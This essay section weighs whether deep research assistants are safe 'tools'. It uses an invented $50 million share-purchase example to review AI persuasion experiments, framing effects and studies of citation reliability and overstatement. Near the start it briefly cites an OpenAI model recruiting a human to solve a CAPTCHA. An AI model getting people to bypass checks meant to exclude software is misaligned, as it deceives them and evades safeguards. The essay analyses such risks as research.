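*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book on AI risk, makes the more recent argument that systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is an OpenAI model that came up with a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The example is awkward for defenders of tool AI, because a system can recruit a person using only words. But it didn't involve a deep research assistant, and a model that asks a stranger for help needs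 a way to contact them, which a well-confined assistant lacks.

### Answers that are dangerous in themselves

Leaving a person to decide whether to act on the system's answers gives no protection if that person wants to do harm. A chemist planning an attack could mix the chemicals herself. Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could use Scientist AI to design a biological weapon, improve an explosive or write propaganda.

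OpenAI's early ratings of deep research reflected this concern. In February 2025, OpenAI rated the product Medium on each of four kinds of risk: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. The scale was Low, Medium, High and Critical, and the company's rules at the time allowed it to release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place. A product that mainly read and wrote reports was therefore one level below a rating that would have barred its release.

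Those ratings are now out of date. OpenAI revised its framework soon afterwards, and its *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the first under the new version, put both models below the High threshold in biology and chemistry. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent as High in that category. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quotes the company's reason, that the model might "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm".

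ChatGPT agent could act as well as answer, but the warning was mainly about scientific knowledge. Removing its ability to book a holiday would not have made that knowledge less useful to a novice. So an assistant's rating can go out of date when its developer gives it a newer model, even if the assistant still only writes reports.

Bengio and colleagues would add a guardrail. A second copy of the system would estimate the chance that a question or answer could lead to serious harm, and block the answer if the chance was above a set limit. They say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it monitors, and that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements. A guardrail will also have difficulty with facts that are useful to both an attacker and a vaccine researcher, because the harm depends on what the reader means to do with them.

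Defenders of tool AI can reply that an agent with the same knowledge would be worse, since it could order the materials as well as give the advice. That seems right, but it supports only the claim that answering is safer than acting, not that answering is safe. Dangerous information is a problem for today's assistants, though how serious it is depends on the model and its safeguards. It matters little when an analyst asks about a company's debts.

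### Answers that persuade

Persuasion can affect even a well-meaning reader. Karnofsky relied on the user to consider a tool's answer and reject it if she disliked it. If the system is good at changing her mind, she may be less able to do that.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI models with human persuaders, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

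The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. They had time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The AI models had instructions to persuade by providing information, the method that had worked best in an earlier study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). That study, *How do AI models persuade?*, had more than 76,000 participants and covered 19 models and over 700 political issues.

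In the first two experiments, the AI models moved opinion 13.9 points more than the neutral chat did. They moved it 6 points more than the debaters did in the first experiment and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did in the third. In the second experiment, the researchers gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written. They also tested an AI limited to writing about as briefly and slowly as a debater.

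| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI held to a debater's length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it could no longer write so much so quickly. The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether participants felt that the persuader had made things up.

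These results suggest that the number of claims accounted for much of the persuasive effect. They don't prove it, because the restriction also changed the length and speed of the messages. The researchers also can't say why more claims persuade. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular reader.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

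Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new donation.

These figures don't apply directly to research reports. The AI models' task was to persuade, whereas a deep research assistant isn't told to make the analyst buy. The models could also respond to each objection during a conversation, but a report is mostly fixed once written. The participants were taking a paid survey and had little to lose by changing their minds about a policy, so a professional with the fund's money at stake may be harder to persuade.

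The possible mechanism is still a concern because a research report is full of checkable claims. If the assistant relied too much on the company's own publicity, the analyst could read forty statements in favour of the purchase and three against, all of them true. She might find the longer list convincing even though nobody meant to convince her. But claims can also persuade people of things that are true. Hackenburg and colleagues note that accurate AI could leave people better informed, though the accuracy of the models in their experiments varied widely.

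In February 2025, OpenAI scored deep research on four risks, including persuasion. Persuasion is not among the three categories in OpenAI's revised framework, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

This objection is the closest of the three to the analyst's situation, although the evidence for it is indirect. She might well judge the company more soberly in six months, but the fund needs her answer by morning.

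## The case that the report already makes the decision

Someone may accept that an assistant is safer if it can't act, and still doubt that it leaves the decision to the person who asked. By the time our analyst finishes reading the report, the assistant has chosen what she sees, how much each source counts and how favourable the report sounds. If those choices settle the question, all she has left to do is place the order.

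An invented example shows where this could happen. The block costs $50 million. The company's profits have grown four years running, and its shares are cheap beside those of rivals. One customer accounts for 30 per cent of sales, and its contract comes up for renewal in eight months. The company says the talks are going well, but a trade magazine quotes an unnamed manager who says the customer is also talking to a competitor. In a year the block will be worth $60 million if the customer renews and $35 million if it leaves, so the fund stands to gain $10 million or lose $15 million.

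### What the assistant leaves out

Suppose the magazine is behind a paywall. *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early uses of these assistants in medicine and notes that they can't retrieve paywalled journal articles. It adds that they may favour English-language publications from Western countries, and that users can't see how the software decides which evidence is most relevant. Paying customers can now connect some subscription sources, which partly solves the paywall problem. But an analyst without that connection would read only the company's own account of the talks and would have no reason to suspect that there was another.

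A report can leave out options as well as evidence. The seller might accept $47 million, but the analyst asked only whether the block was worth buying at the price. Her question is partly responsible for the omission, because an assistant that answers it exactly has no reason to mention a lower offer.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, borrows a list of ten issues that people face when making a decision. They include what the options are, what could follow from each option, which of those outcomes would happen, how much anyone would care about them, and how to trade them off. A system that influences the early items on this list can greatly narrow the choice while leaving the final step to a person.

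The timing of the synthesis may matter too. In *Who's Sense is This?*, Cheng and Houben (2026) point out that when people make sense of large amounts of information, their understanding is vague for most of the process. Earlier research on people working together found that someone who sees another person's insight at this stage may fix on it without checking its quality. Cheng and Houben think AI could have the same effect. In their example, an AI system helping detectives links clues into a story, fills the gaps with assumptions, and presents the result as a diagram with confident captions. The detectives may then start to relate the clues in the same way.

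The position paper is short and reports no experiment, so it offers a reason for concern but little evidence. Our analyst still fits its description, because the assistant's account of the company will probably be the first one she has.

### How much a rumour counts

Now suppose the assistant did find the magazine article. It has to weigh the company's assurance against the word of an anonymous manager. If it puts the chance of renewal at 70 per cent, the fund's expected gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15, or $2.5 million. If it gives the rumour a little more weight and puts the chance at 60 per cent, the expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15, or zero.

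So a small difference in how much the assistant trusts one unnamed source can remove the case for buying. Deciding how much to trust that source is still analysis by the test in Parasuraman and colleagues' 2000 paper, because it concerns what will happen and not how much anyone would mind. The analyst could improve the estimate by asking people in the industry about the customer, but only if the report shows her how much depends on those two sources. Wong and colleagues list misweighted evidence as a risk of deep research. In medicine, an assistant might give a small early trial as much weight as a large one, and a doctor who reads only the synthesis would have trouble noticing.

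### Two reports from the same sources

Suppose everyone agrees on the 70 per cent figure. The first report sets out the growing profits and the low price on one side and the customer and the rumour on the other, then gives the two outcomes and their chances. The second report contains the same facts and figures but opens with "The shares are attractive at this price."

Every fact in the second report is correct. The shares look attractive because their expected gain is $2.5 million, but that figure weighs a dollar lost the same as a dollar gained. Many funds give losses more weight. If a fund's clients tend to withdraw their money after a bad year, its managers might count every lost dollar double. For them the purchase scores 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 × 2, or −2, and they should decline. The purchase stops being worthwhile once a lost dollar counts for more than about 1.56 gained dollars.

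The time horizon also matters. Suppose a company that lost its main customer would replace most of the business within five years, so that the block would then be worth $47 million. A fund that can wait that long risks losing $3 million instead of $15 million. For simplicity, the gain in the table stays the same.

| The fund | Gain if the customer stays | Loss if the customer leaves | Weight on a loss | Score | Answer |
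|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells within a year, treats gains and losses alike | $10m | $15m | 1 | +2.5 | Buy |
| Sells within a year, counts losses double | $10m | $15m | 2 | −2.0 | Decline |
| Holds for five years, counts losses double | $10m | $3m | 2 | +5.2 | Buy |
| Sells within a year, counts losses double, pays $47m | $13m | $12m | 2 | +1.9 | Buy |

The fund in the second row should decline to buy at $50 million, but the fourth row shows that it should buy at $47 million. If the report doesn't mention making a lower offer, the fund may miss a purchase that would have suited it.

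An assistant can't learn from the company's filings which of these funds it is working for. It may ask how long the fund will hold the shares, but unless someone tells it how willing the fund is to risk losses, it has to assume an answer in order to call the shares attractive. That assumption makes the second report a case of decision selection by the 2000 paper's criterion, even though "attractive" sounds like a description of the shares.

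The first report also reflects values, since the assistant chose which facts were worth listing and in what order. But it leaves the calculation unfinished, and the analyst has to complete it with her own view of losses.

It is hard to say how often real reports look like the second one, but the developers' own examples suggest that some do. Wong and colleagues give seven sample queries for clinicians and academics. Most ask for an explanation, a comparison or a draft, but one asks which biomarkers (measurable signs in the body) are "sufficiently validated" to help choose patients for immunotherapy. How much validation is sufficient depends on how bad it would be to treat the wrong patient or turn away the right one, so the query invites a value judgement even though it looks like a question of fact.

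People picked these examples to show what the products can do, so we can't infer from them what share of users ask for advice or how often an assistant gives it unasked.

### When advice becomes a decision

An analyst can ignore a report's recommendation, but it in effect becomes the decision when she adopts it without weighing the evidence or the alternatives. If changing only the report's conclusion from "buy" to "decline" would have led her to decline, her judgement added nothing to the decision.

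From outside, it can be hard to tell a de facto decision by the assistant from a real decision by the analyst. Suppose the assistant makes 200 recommendations in a year and 20 of them are wrong. An analyst who follows them all agrees with the assistant every time. A careful colleague who rejects 15 of the wrong ones and none of the good ones agrees with it 185 times, or 92.5 per cent of the time. In the fund's records, both would appear to take the assistant's advice nearly always, even though only the colleague is making decisions.

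Both analysts use a system at level 4 on the ten-level scale. Parasuraman and colleagues would allow that level even for a risky purchase, because a person still makes the choice. That reason doesn't apply if the person never refuses what the system suggests. For the first analyst, who only places the orders, the assistant works like a system much higher on the scale.

Following the assistant may still be sensible. If it is right 180 times in 200 and she would have been right 150 times alone, the fund does better when she follows it. But the fund has then automated its decisions, and it should judge the arrangement by the paper's limit on automating risky decisions.

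Miller has a more general objection to systems that recommend. He asks his readers to imagine two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always announces the right answer, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and tells you what counts for and against it. When Miller put the choice to an audience of more than 100 people, three preferred Bluster. (That is a measure of whose company people would like, and they might still follow Bluster with a deadline in the morning.)

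In Miller's account, a recommendation takes control away from the person who has to decide. It tends to make people fixate on one option and look for evidence about that option alone. The usual remedy is to explain why the system recommends it, but this can make the problem worse, because the explanation gives reasons for the recommended option and against the others. Our analyst would learn why the shares are attractive, but if she preferred to decline, she would get little help in working out whether her reasons were good.

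Miller would rather have software that supplies evidence about whatever options the user is considering. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people made more accurate decisions with this approach than with recommendations. Miller limits the proposal to medium- or high-stakes decisions, made infrequently by someone who is accountable for them and has time to explore. A $50 million purchase meets most of those conditions, although the analyst may not feel that she has much time.

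Miller's argument counts against the second report and mostly supports the first. Wong and colleagues worry about both. They fear that doctors who rely on "predigested syntheses" will lose the ability to appraise evidence, and that trainees may never acquire it. They also cite researchers who had AI systems write reviews of the dermatology literature, and who worry that an author who starts from an AI draft may end up with a distorted picture of the field. A balanced list of evidence could distort a reader's picture as easily as a recommendation could, if the list is all the reader knows.

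But Miller also says that people often ignore recommendations, which is a reason to doubt that recommendations take over so easily. He describes a study in which expert board-game players had an AI assistant, and many did not really engage with its suggestions or explanations. A report doesn't determine the decision if its reader ignores it, so the argument depends on how often readers check what they get, which experiments would have to measure.

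### Summaries that change what people would buy

The best evidence that a synthesis can sway a choice without recommending anything comes from research on shopping. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) compared the tone of product reviews and news interviews with that of summaries written by language models. The tone changed in 26.42 per cent of cases, and in 10.12 per cent the summary gave noticeably more weight to the beginning of the text than to its middle.

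An earlier version of the work, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, explains the method. The researchers had language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model labelled each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted the pairs whose labels differed. On the Amazon reviews, the share of pairs that differed ranged from 14.5 per cent for one of Meta's Llama models to 34.5 per cent for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model.

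Newer models did not do better. Alessa and colleagues told peer reviewers that Google's Gemma 3 27B changed the tone of 26.5 per cent of the reviews and 41.9 per cent of the interviews, compared with 16.0 and 24.8 per cent for OpenAI's much older GPT-3.5-turbo. The average across all six models was about 22 per cent for reviews and 30 per cent for interviews.

A change of label doesn't always mean the summary is misleading. One of the researchers' examples is a long review of a Samsung tablet. The buyer likes the price, the apps and the look of it, complains about the storage, the connection and the battery, and ends by saying they are returning it. GPT-3.5-turbo reduced this to four sentences, mostly complaints, and kept the decision to return the tablet. The measure counts this as a shift from neutral to negative, but a shopper might reasonably think the summary had captured the main point.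 One peer reviewer made the related criticism that many texts mix praise and complaint, and the method forces a single label on them.

The researchers then tested whether changes of tone affect people. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 participants read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for those who read the originals. The published paper describes this as people being 32 per cent more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62 per cent.

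The effect is large because the researchers chose summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. Such changes were rare. In the earlier version of the work, 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of the Amazon summaries went from negative to positive, depending on the model, and the most common change was from positive to neutral. The experiment therefore shows how a badly skewed summary can affect a buyer, and a typical summary would presumably have a much smaller effect.

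It is also not certain what the participants did. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* says they chose between two manufacturers of the same kind of product, where one review had a positively skewed summary and the other kept its original tone. If so, 52 per cent would be close to chance, whereas in a yes-or-no question it would mean that about half the readers wanted the product.

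The study differs from our analyst's situation in that the products were cheap, the choice was hypothetical, and the models were far behind those in current deep research assistants. Each summary also covered a single review, while her report draws on many sources that may correct one another. The study is still relevant to her because the summaries stayed within the information stages and didn't advise anyone to buy, yet they changed what participants said they would do.

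*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com, in which AI summaries of hotel reviews raised purchase rates. The summaries also led users to spend less effort on detailed reviews and to explore more hotels. The drop in effort supports the critics, since people moved away from the raw data, but the summaries also widened users' choice of hotels, which weakens their case. The higher purchase rate doesn't settle which effect matters more, as people may have booked sooner because they had found something suitable.

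### Human writers also select

Defenders of the assistants can reply that every summary has these faults. A librarian who picks twelve books out of a thousand hides the rest, and brokers' notes and review articles also select and frame evidence. An area chair made this point about interviews when assessing a paper by Alessa and colleagues. They had argued that all parts of an interview were equally valid, and the chair answered that summarising would then have no purpose.

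The analyst's own search would also be incomplete and selective. In a few hours, she might read four or five filings, chosen by habit, and never look for the trade magazine. An assistant that reads hundreds of pages could easily leave her better informed.

She can also question the report and ask for more rewrites in one evening than a colleague or broker would agree to. She could ask for the strongest case against buying, the calculation with losses counted double, or a list of what the assistant read and left out.

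This reply refutes the broad claim that a synthesis takes the decision away from the reader simply because it selects information. If that were true, people who relied on an encyclopedia would not be making their own decisions. The reply is weaker when a report ends in a recommendation. A human analyst's "buy" recommendation also contains an assumption about losses, and a manager who signs whatever her analyst writes has also handed over the decision.

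Some differences remain. A colleague at the fund knows how the clients reacted to the last bad year, while the assistant has only the information people have given it or let it access. A systematic review, the most formal kind of review article, states its search terms and its rules for including studies, so another researcher can dispute them. ChatGPT provides a history of its searches, but the history doesn't show why it gave one source more weight than another. Cheng and Houben also wonder whether an AI company might favour its sponsors' hotels when helping people plan trips. Human advisers have long taken commissions too, though, and disclosure would be the remedy in both cases.

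Scale makes a bigger difference. If forty funds each employ an analyst, some will find the magazine article. If all forty use the same assistant and it can't get past the paywall, they will all miss the article, and a second opinion from another fund will seem to confirm the first.

Asking the assistant again doesn't fully solve this, since a second run may hit the same paywall. Asking again works better for changing assumptions than for finding missing sources, because the figures are already in the report and only the weights need to change. But the analyst would ask for losses to count double only if she had noticed that the word "attractive" depended on how the assistant had weighted them.

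## Whether the reports are reliable enough for the advice to apply

An analyst can allow for a report's assumption about losses and still go wrong because the report gets facts wrong or omits half the evidence. Parasuraman and colleagues' advice to heavily automate information depends on knowing how reliable the system is. Since 2025, researchers have published failure rates for deep research assistants ranging from a few per cent to over 90 per cent. Much of that range exists because the researchers defined failure differently.

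Suppose the analyst's report contains four mistakes. It cites a credit-rating notice that no agency issued. It cites the company's annual report for a debt figure that isn't there. It leaves out the trade magazine's story about the largest customer. And it turns the company's remark that renewal talks are going well into a statement that the customer will renew.

| Failure | How researchers test for it | Weakness of the test |
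|---|---|---|
| A source that does not exist | Open each link and see whether a page loads | A dead link may have worked last month |
| A real source that does not support the claim | Compare the sentence with the page it cites | The sentence may be true anyway |
| A relevant source left out | Compare the report with one that specialists wrote on the same topic | Other specialists might have chosen other sources |
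| A conclusion stronger than its sources | Collect evidence for and against it from all the cited sources, then grade its wording | People disagree about how much caution is enough |

Language models do most of this checking because there is so much of it. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of public AI search products, required about 80,000 comparisons between a statement and a source. The results depend on how accurately the model judges, so researchers usually have people repeat a sample of its work.

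### Working links and missing support

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on 130 research questions, using software that let the models search the web and write cited reports. A program then fetched the page linked from each cited sentence and checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the sentence's facts. A sentence failed the last check if the page contradicted it or did not mention it, or if the result was inconclusive.

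| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Sentences the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |

Citations from the eleven OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models nearly always led to a real page on the right subject, but on average the page supported the sentence citing it about 55 per cent of the time. The study came out in May 2026, and the developers have since released newer models.

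The link test is also the closest thing here to a count of invented sources. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159, and some of the other models' failures came from paywalls, deleted pages or slow connections, so models seem to rarely invent web addresses when they search as they write. The test would not catch an invented title or author attached to a working address. Onweller and colleagues also cite Yuan and colleagues (2026), who found hallucinated citations at rates of 11 to 57 per cent across commercial models. Yuan and colleagues studied references in scientific writing, which may explain some of the difference.

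More worryingly, citations became less reliable as searches grew longer. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use their search tools. Sources supported 79 per cent of GPT-5.4's cited sentences with two uses, 46 per cent with ten and 17 per cent with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's figure fell less, from 80 to 58 per cent. At every search length, over 92 per cent of the links worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that the models were collecting more material than they could keep track of.

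The method could explain part of the fall, though. When a passage ended with a citation, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. If a longer search led a model to write longer passages between citations, more sentences would fail.

These figures also don't measure how well the products people buy perform. For *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected reports from OpenAI's and Google's deep research assistants in July 2025. In OpenAI's reports, 79 per cent of cited statements matched their sources, compared with 73 per cent in Google's. OpenAI's assistant then ran on a model called o3. When the researchers gave o3 ordinary search tools and let it use them five times, only 31 per cent of its cited statements matched. The product presumably searched much more and still did far better, so long searches need not make a report unreliable if the developer builds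 a system around the model to manage the material. Li and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a separate writing stage.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for where the errors enter. They studied three open-source systems in which separate components search, take notes and write the report, and checked each component's sentences against the material it had received. Components that summarised a single document made mistakes in 1 to 15 per cent of sentences, but a component of Nvidia's AI-Q that summarised all the results of a search together made them in 62 per cent. Some were invented facts and others were missing or incomplete citations. The component that assembled AI-Q's final reports introduced 85 per cent of the errors in them, and about a third of those were claims that nothing in its input fully supported.

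People who repeated 50 of these judgements agreed with the automatic judge on 76 per cent of them, so the exact rates are rough. But the difference between one document and many is very large. An analyst could reasonably trust an assistant's summary of one annual report more than its comparison of ten, although the comparison is usually why she wanted the assistant.

The *DeepTRACE* audit used a more lenient test, checking whether any source listed in an answer supported a statement, even if the answer cited the wrong one. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked the products 303 questions and reported results as of 27 August 2025.

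| Product | Statements no listed source supported | Citations that supported their statement | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| You.com deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

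The first column counts only statements relevant to the question. OpenAI's product was clearly the best on this measure, but its answers averaged 142 statements, so a typical one would still contain about fifteen relevant statements without support.

Some of the other figures look doubtful. The paper reports that 58 per cent of Perplexity's citations supported their statements, but also that its sources supported almost none of its relevant statements. Both seem possible only if nearly all the good citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The paper also gives two different figures for Gemini's citations, 50.3 and 40.3 per cent. The judge's verdicts on support correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and the researchers could not read roughly 15 per cent of the sources. The ranking of the products may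 well be sound, but a fund should not plan around the individual percentages, which also describe the products as they were a year ago.

### What the reports leave out

To measure omissions, researchers need some idea of what a complete report would contain. Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScholar-Bench*, gave AI systems only the abstract of each of 63 recent computer science papers and asked them to write the section that reviews earlier research. The researchers used a language model to extract the essential facts from each paper's own section and to pick out its important references, meaning those that a writer could not drop or replace with another source.

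An automatic judge rated sections written by OpenAI's deep research model as better organised than the experts' sections 86 per cent of the time. But the model's sections contained only 39 per cent of the facts the experts thought essential and 19 per cent of the references they thought important.

The researchers then gave their own system all the important references from the human-written sections, and the share of essential facts it included rose from 31 to 53 per cent. Failing to find sources therefore explains only some of the omissions, because the system still left out nearly half of the essential facts when it had the right sources. If our analyst connects a subscription database, the assistant might find the right sources but still leave out essential facts from them.

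These scores are harsh in one respect, because the human authors' own sections were the standard and so got full marks automatically. A second specialist writing about the same paper would also have missed some of the first one's references. People and the automatic judge agreed on whether a reference was important only 66 per cent of the time, which suggests there is a lot of room for different choices. The systems could also search only one preprint server, although letting the researchers' own system search the wider web hardly improved its coverage of important references. The models date from 2025.

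In *ReportBench*, Li and colleagues asked OpenAI's and Google's assistants for surveys of 100 academic topics and compared the references with those in published surveys. Both assistants recovered only 3 to 4 per cent of the published references, but this figure reflects the length of their reference lists more than the quality. The published surveys cited 153 works on average and OpenAI's reports cited about ten, so even a perfect choice of ten would have recovered only 6.5 per cent. The share of the assistants' references that also appeared in the published survey is more useful. It was 39 per cent for OpenAI's reports and 15 per cent for Google's, which cited three times as many works.

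Another way to look for omissions is to ask the same question twice. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, asked Asta, a research assistant for academic literature, ten questions on 29 October 2025 and again four days later. The second report repeated 21 of the 22 works cited in the first for one question, but only 13 of 38 for another. The number of works Asta marked as relevant during its search didn't predict how many it cited, so it made some further selection that users could not see.

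Both reports could be good despite citing different works, since several papers may establish the same point. But a reader of the second report would not know about the 25 works that had dropped out, and one successful test of an assistant is weak evidence that its next run will succeed.

### Slanted answers and overstated conclusions

A report can cite real sources accurately and still mislead by giving only one side. *DeepTRACE* takes 168 of its questions from a website that sets out both sides of public controversies. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues called an answer one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against the view implied in the question. OpenAI's assistant failed this easy test 55 per cent of the time, and Copilot failed it 95 per cent of the time.

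The one-sided answers are partly excusable because the questions were leading. One question was why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, and a list of reasons is a fair answer. However, when the researchers asked OpenAI's assistant about the same debate from each side, it gave one-sided answers in opposite directions. An analyst who asks why the block is a good buy may get a well-sourced case for buying it, and an equally well-sourced case against if she asks why it is a bad one.

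The most recent evaluation, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026), measures how far conclusions go beyond their evidence. The researchers gave seven systems questions from four existing tests and extracted the main conclusions from each report. Two AI programs then searched the full text of the cited sources, one for evidence that supported the conclusion and the other for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge compared the conclusion with everything they found and scored it from 1 (a faithful summary) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more counts as a material overstatement, and 4 or more as a severe one.

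The table gives the results for five of the systems on the largest set of questions.

| System | Conclusions materially overstated | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 52% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

These models are much newer than the ones in the 2025 studies, so overstatement persists in newer systems. Only Gemini's entry is a commercial deep research product, though. The GPT and Claude entries are models with a search tool, and OpenAI's own deep research product might do better or worse.

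The judge may also be too strict. A person who graded a sample found a material problem in 62 per cent of the conclusions the judge had flagged. Two people who graded the same 73 conclusions gave identical scores only 58 per cent of the time. The big difference between Gemini and the rest is probably real despite this uncertainty, but the difference between 52 and 60 per cent may not be.

One report sentence in the study claimed that a method for training AI on data from several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences in their data while strictly preserving privacy. The sources showed that the method reduces both this problem and the privacy risk but eliminates neither. Other conclusions combined separate findings into untested claims, such as that three ways of saving computing time would all work together.

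Singha Roy and colleagues noticed that the system overstated more when asked which of two approaches looked more promising and why. Such a question implies that there is a winner, and the system drops qualifications to justify one. "Is this block worth buying?" has the same form. An analyst who wants careful findings might do better to ask what would make the purchase good or bad.

The researchers also found that the systems often cited pages they had not opened. Luna opened 19 per cent of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent. For the rest, they relied on search results, which for Luna were extracts of about 585 characters. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, material overstatements fell from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet 5. Either change alone did much less. Developers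 can therefore probably reduce overstatement considerably without waiting for a better model.

Earlier research had found a similar tendency in simple summaries. According to Singha Roy and colleagues, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten language models on about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the originals, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to overgeneralise. For example, a finding that a drug helped the patients in one trial might become a claim that it helps patients in general. Those models are old now, but the comparison with human writers is valuable because most later studies of reports lack one.

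### Why the mistakes are hard to notice

When a report omits a source, as with the pension dispute in the earlier example, nothing in the text shows that it is missing. The analyst could find it only by doing her own search, which is the work she hoped to avoid.

Unsupported claims are easier to find in principle, but a link that opens on a relevant page looks like support, so she would have to find the passage and compare it with the sentence. Checking a few citations gives weak protection. Suppose a report has forty cited sentences and their sources support 77 per cent of them, the best rate in Onweller and colleagues' test, so about nine lack support. If she checks five at random, she has roughly a one in four chance of missing all nine.

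Checking every citation can still miss an overstatement. The company did say that the talks were going well, and the report links to the statement. Someone would notice the problem only by comparing the statement with a second source, such as the magazine, or by asking what "going well" has meant in earlier negotiations.

### Compared with a hurried person

Defenders of the assistants can fairly say that these studies compare them with an ideal rather than with the real alternative, a few hours of the analyst's own reading. If the assistant covers 40 per cent of the important facts and she would have covered 25 per cent, the fund is better off with the assistant.

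She might also have used an ordinary chatbot, but the evidence favours deep research. In *DeepTRACE*, 59 per cent of the relevant statements from GPT-5 with normal web search had no support in any listed source, compared with 12.5 per cent for the deep research version.

A claim can be true even if its citation doesn't support it. Li and colleagues had AI models with web access vote on the uncited statements in reports, and the models judged 96 per cent of OpenAI's and 92 per cent of Google's to be correct. Some of the sentences that failed the support tests are probably also true. That helps a reader who only needs correct information, but one who wants to verify a debt figure will follow the link and not find it.

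The comparisons with human work are less encouraging, but most of them use the wrong standard for everyday research. *DeepScholar-Bench* and *ReportBench* compare the assistants with published academic writing by specialists, who weren't working to an overnight deadline. Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025), in *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, came closer to an everyday comparison. They asked OpenAI's and Google's assistants for surveys of research on language technology in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya, and compared the results with published surveys and Google searches. The assistants produced little misinformation, but the Google searches found better, newer and more varied work. This was a small test on a subject with few prominent sources. The researchers graded the reports themselves, and all three had co-written the Ethiopian survey used as a reference.

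A fairer trial would give several analysts the same purchase and deadline, let half of them use the assistant, and count what each group found, missed and got wrong. The group with the assistant might do much better, but the fund would still need to know how the assistant fails. An analyst who reads five of twelve filings herself knows she skipped seven, but if she relies on a report, she may think the assistant covered them all.

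### What a demonstration of reliability would need

A fund would have to test the product its analysts use, with the same settings and connected databases, on questions like theirs, because a model's score alone would not show whether the reports are reliable enough. Azime and colleagues designed their test questions so that users could replace the part about African languages with another subject, and they mention financial market studies as one possibility. Past purchases would make good test cases, provided the assistant could see only what was available at the time, since it might otherwise find out how the shares had done.

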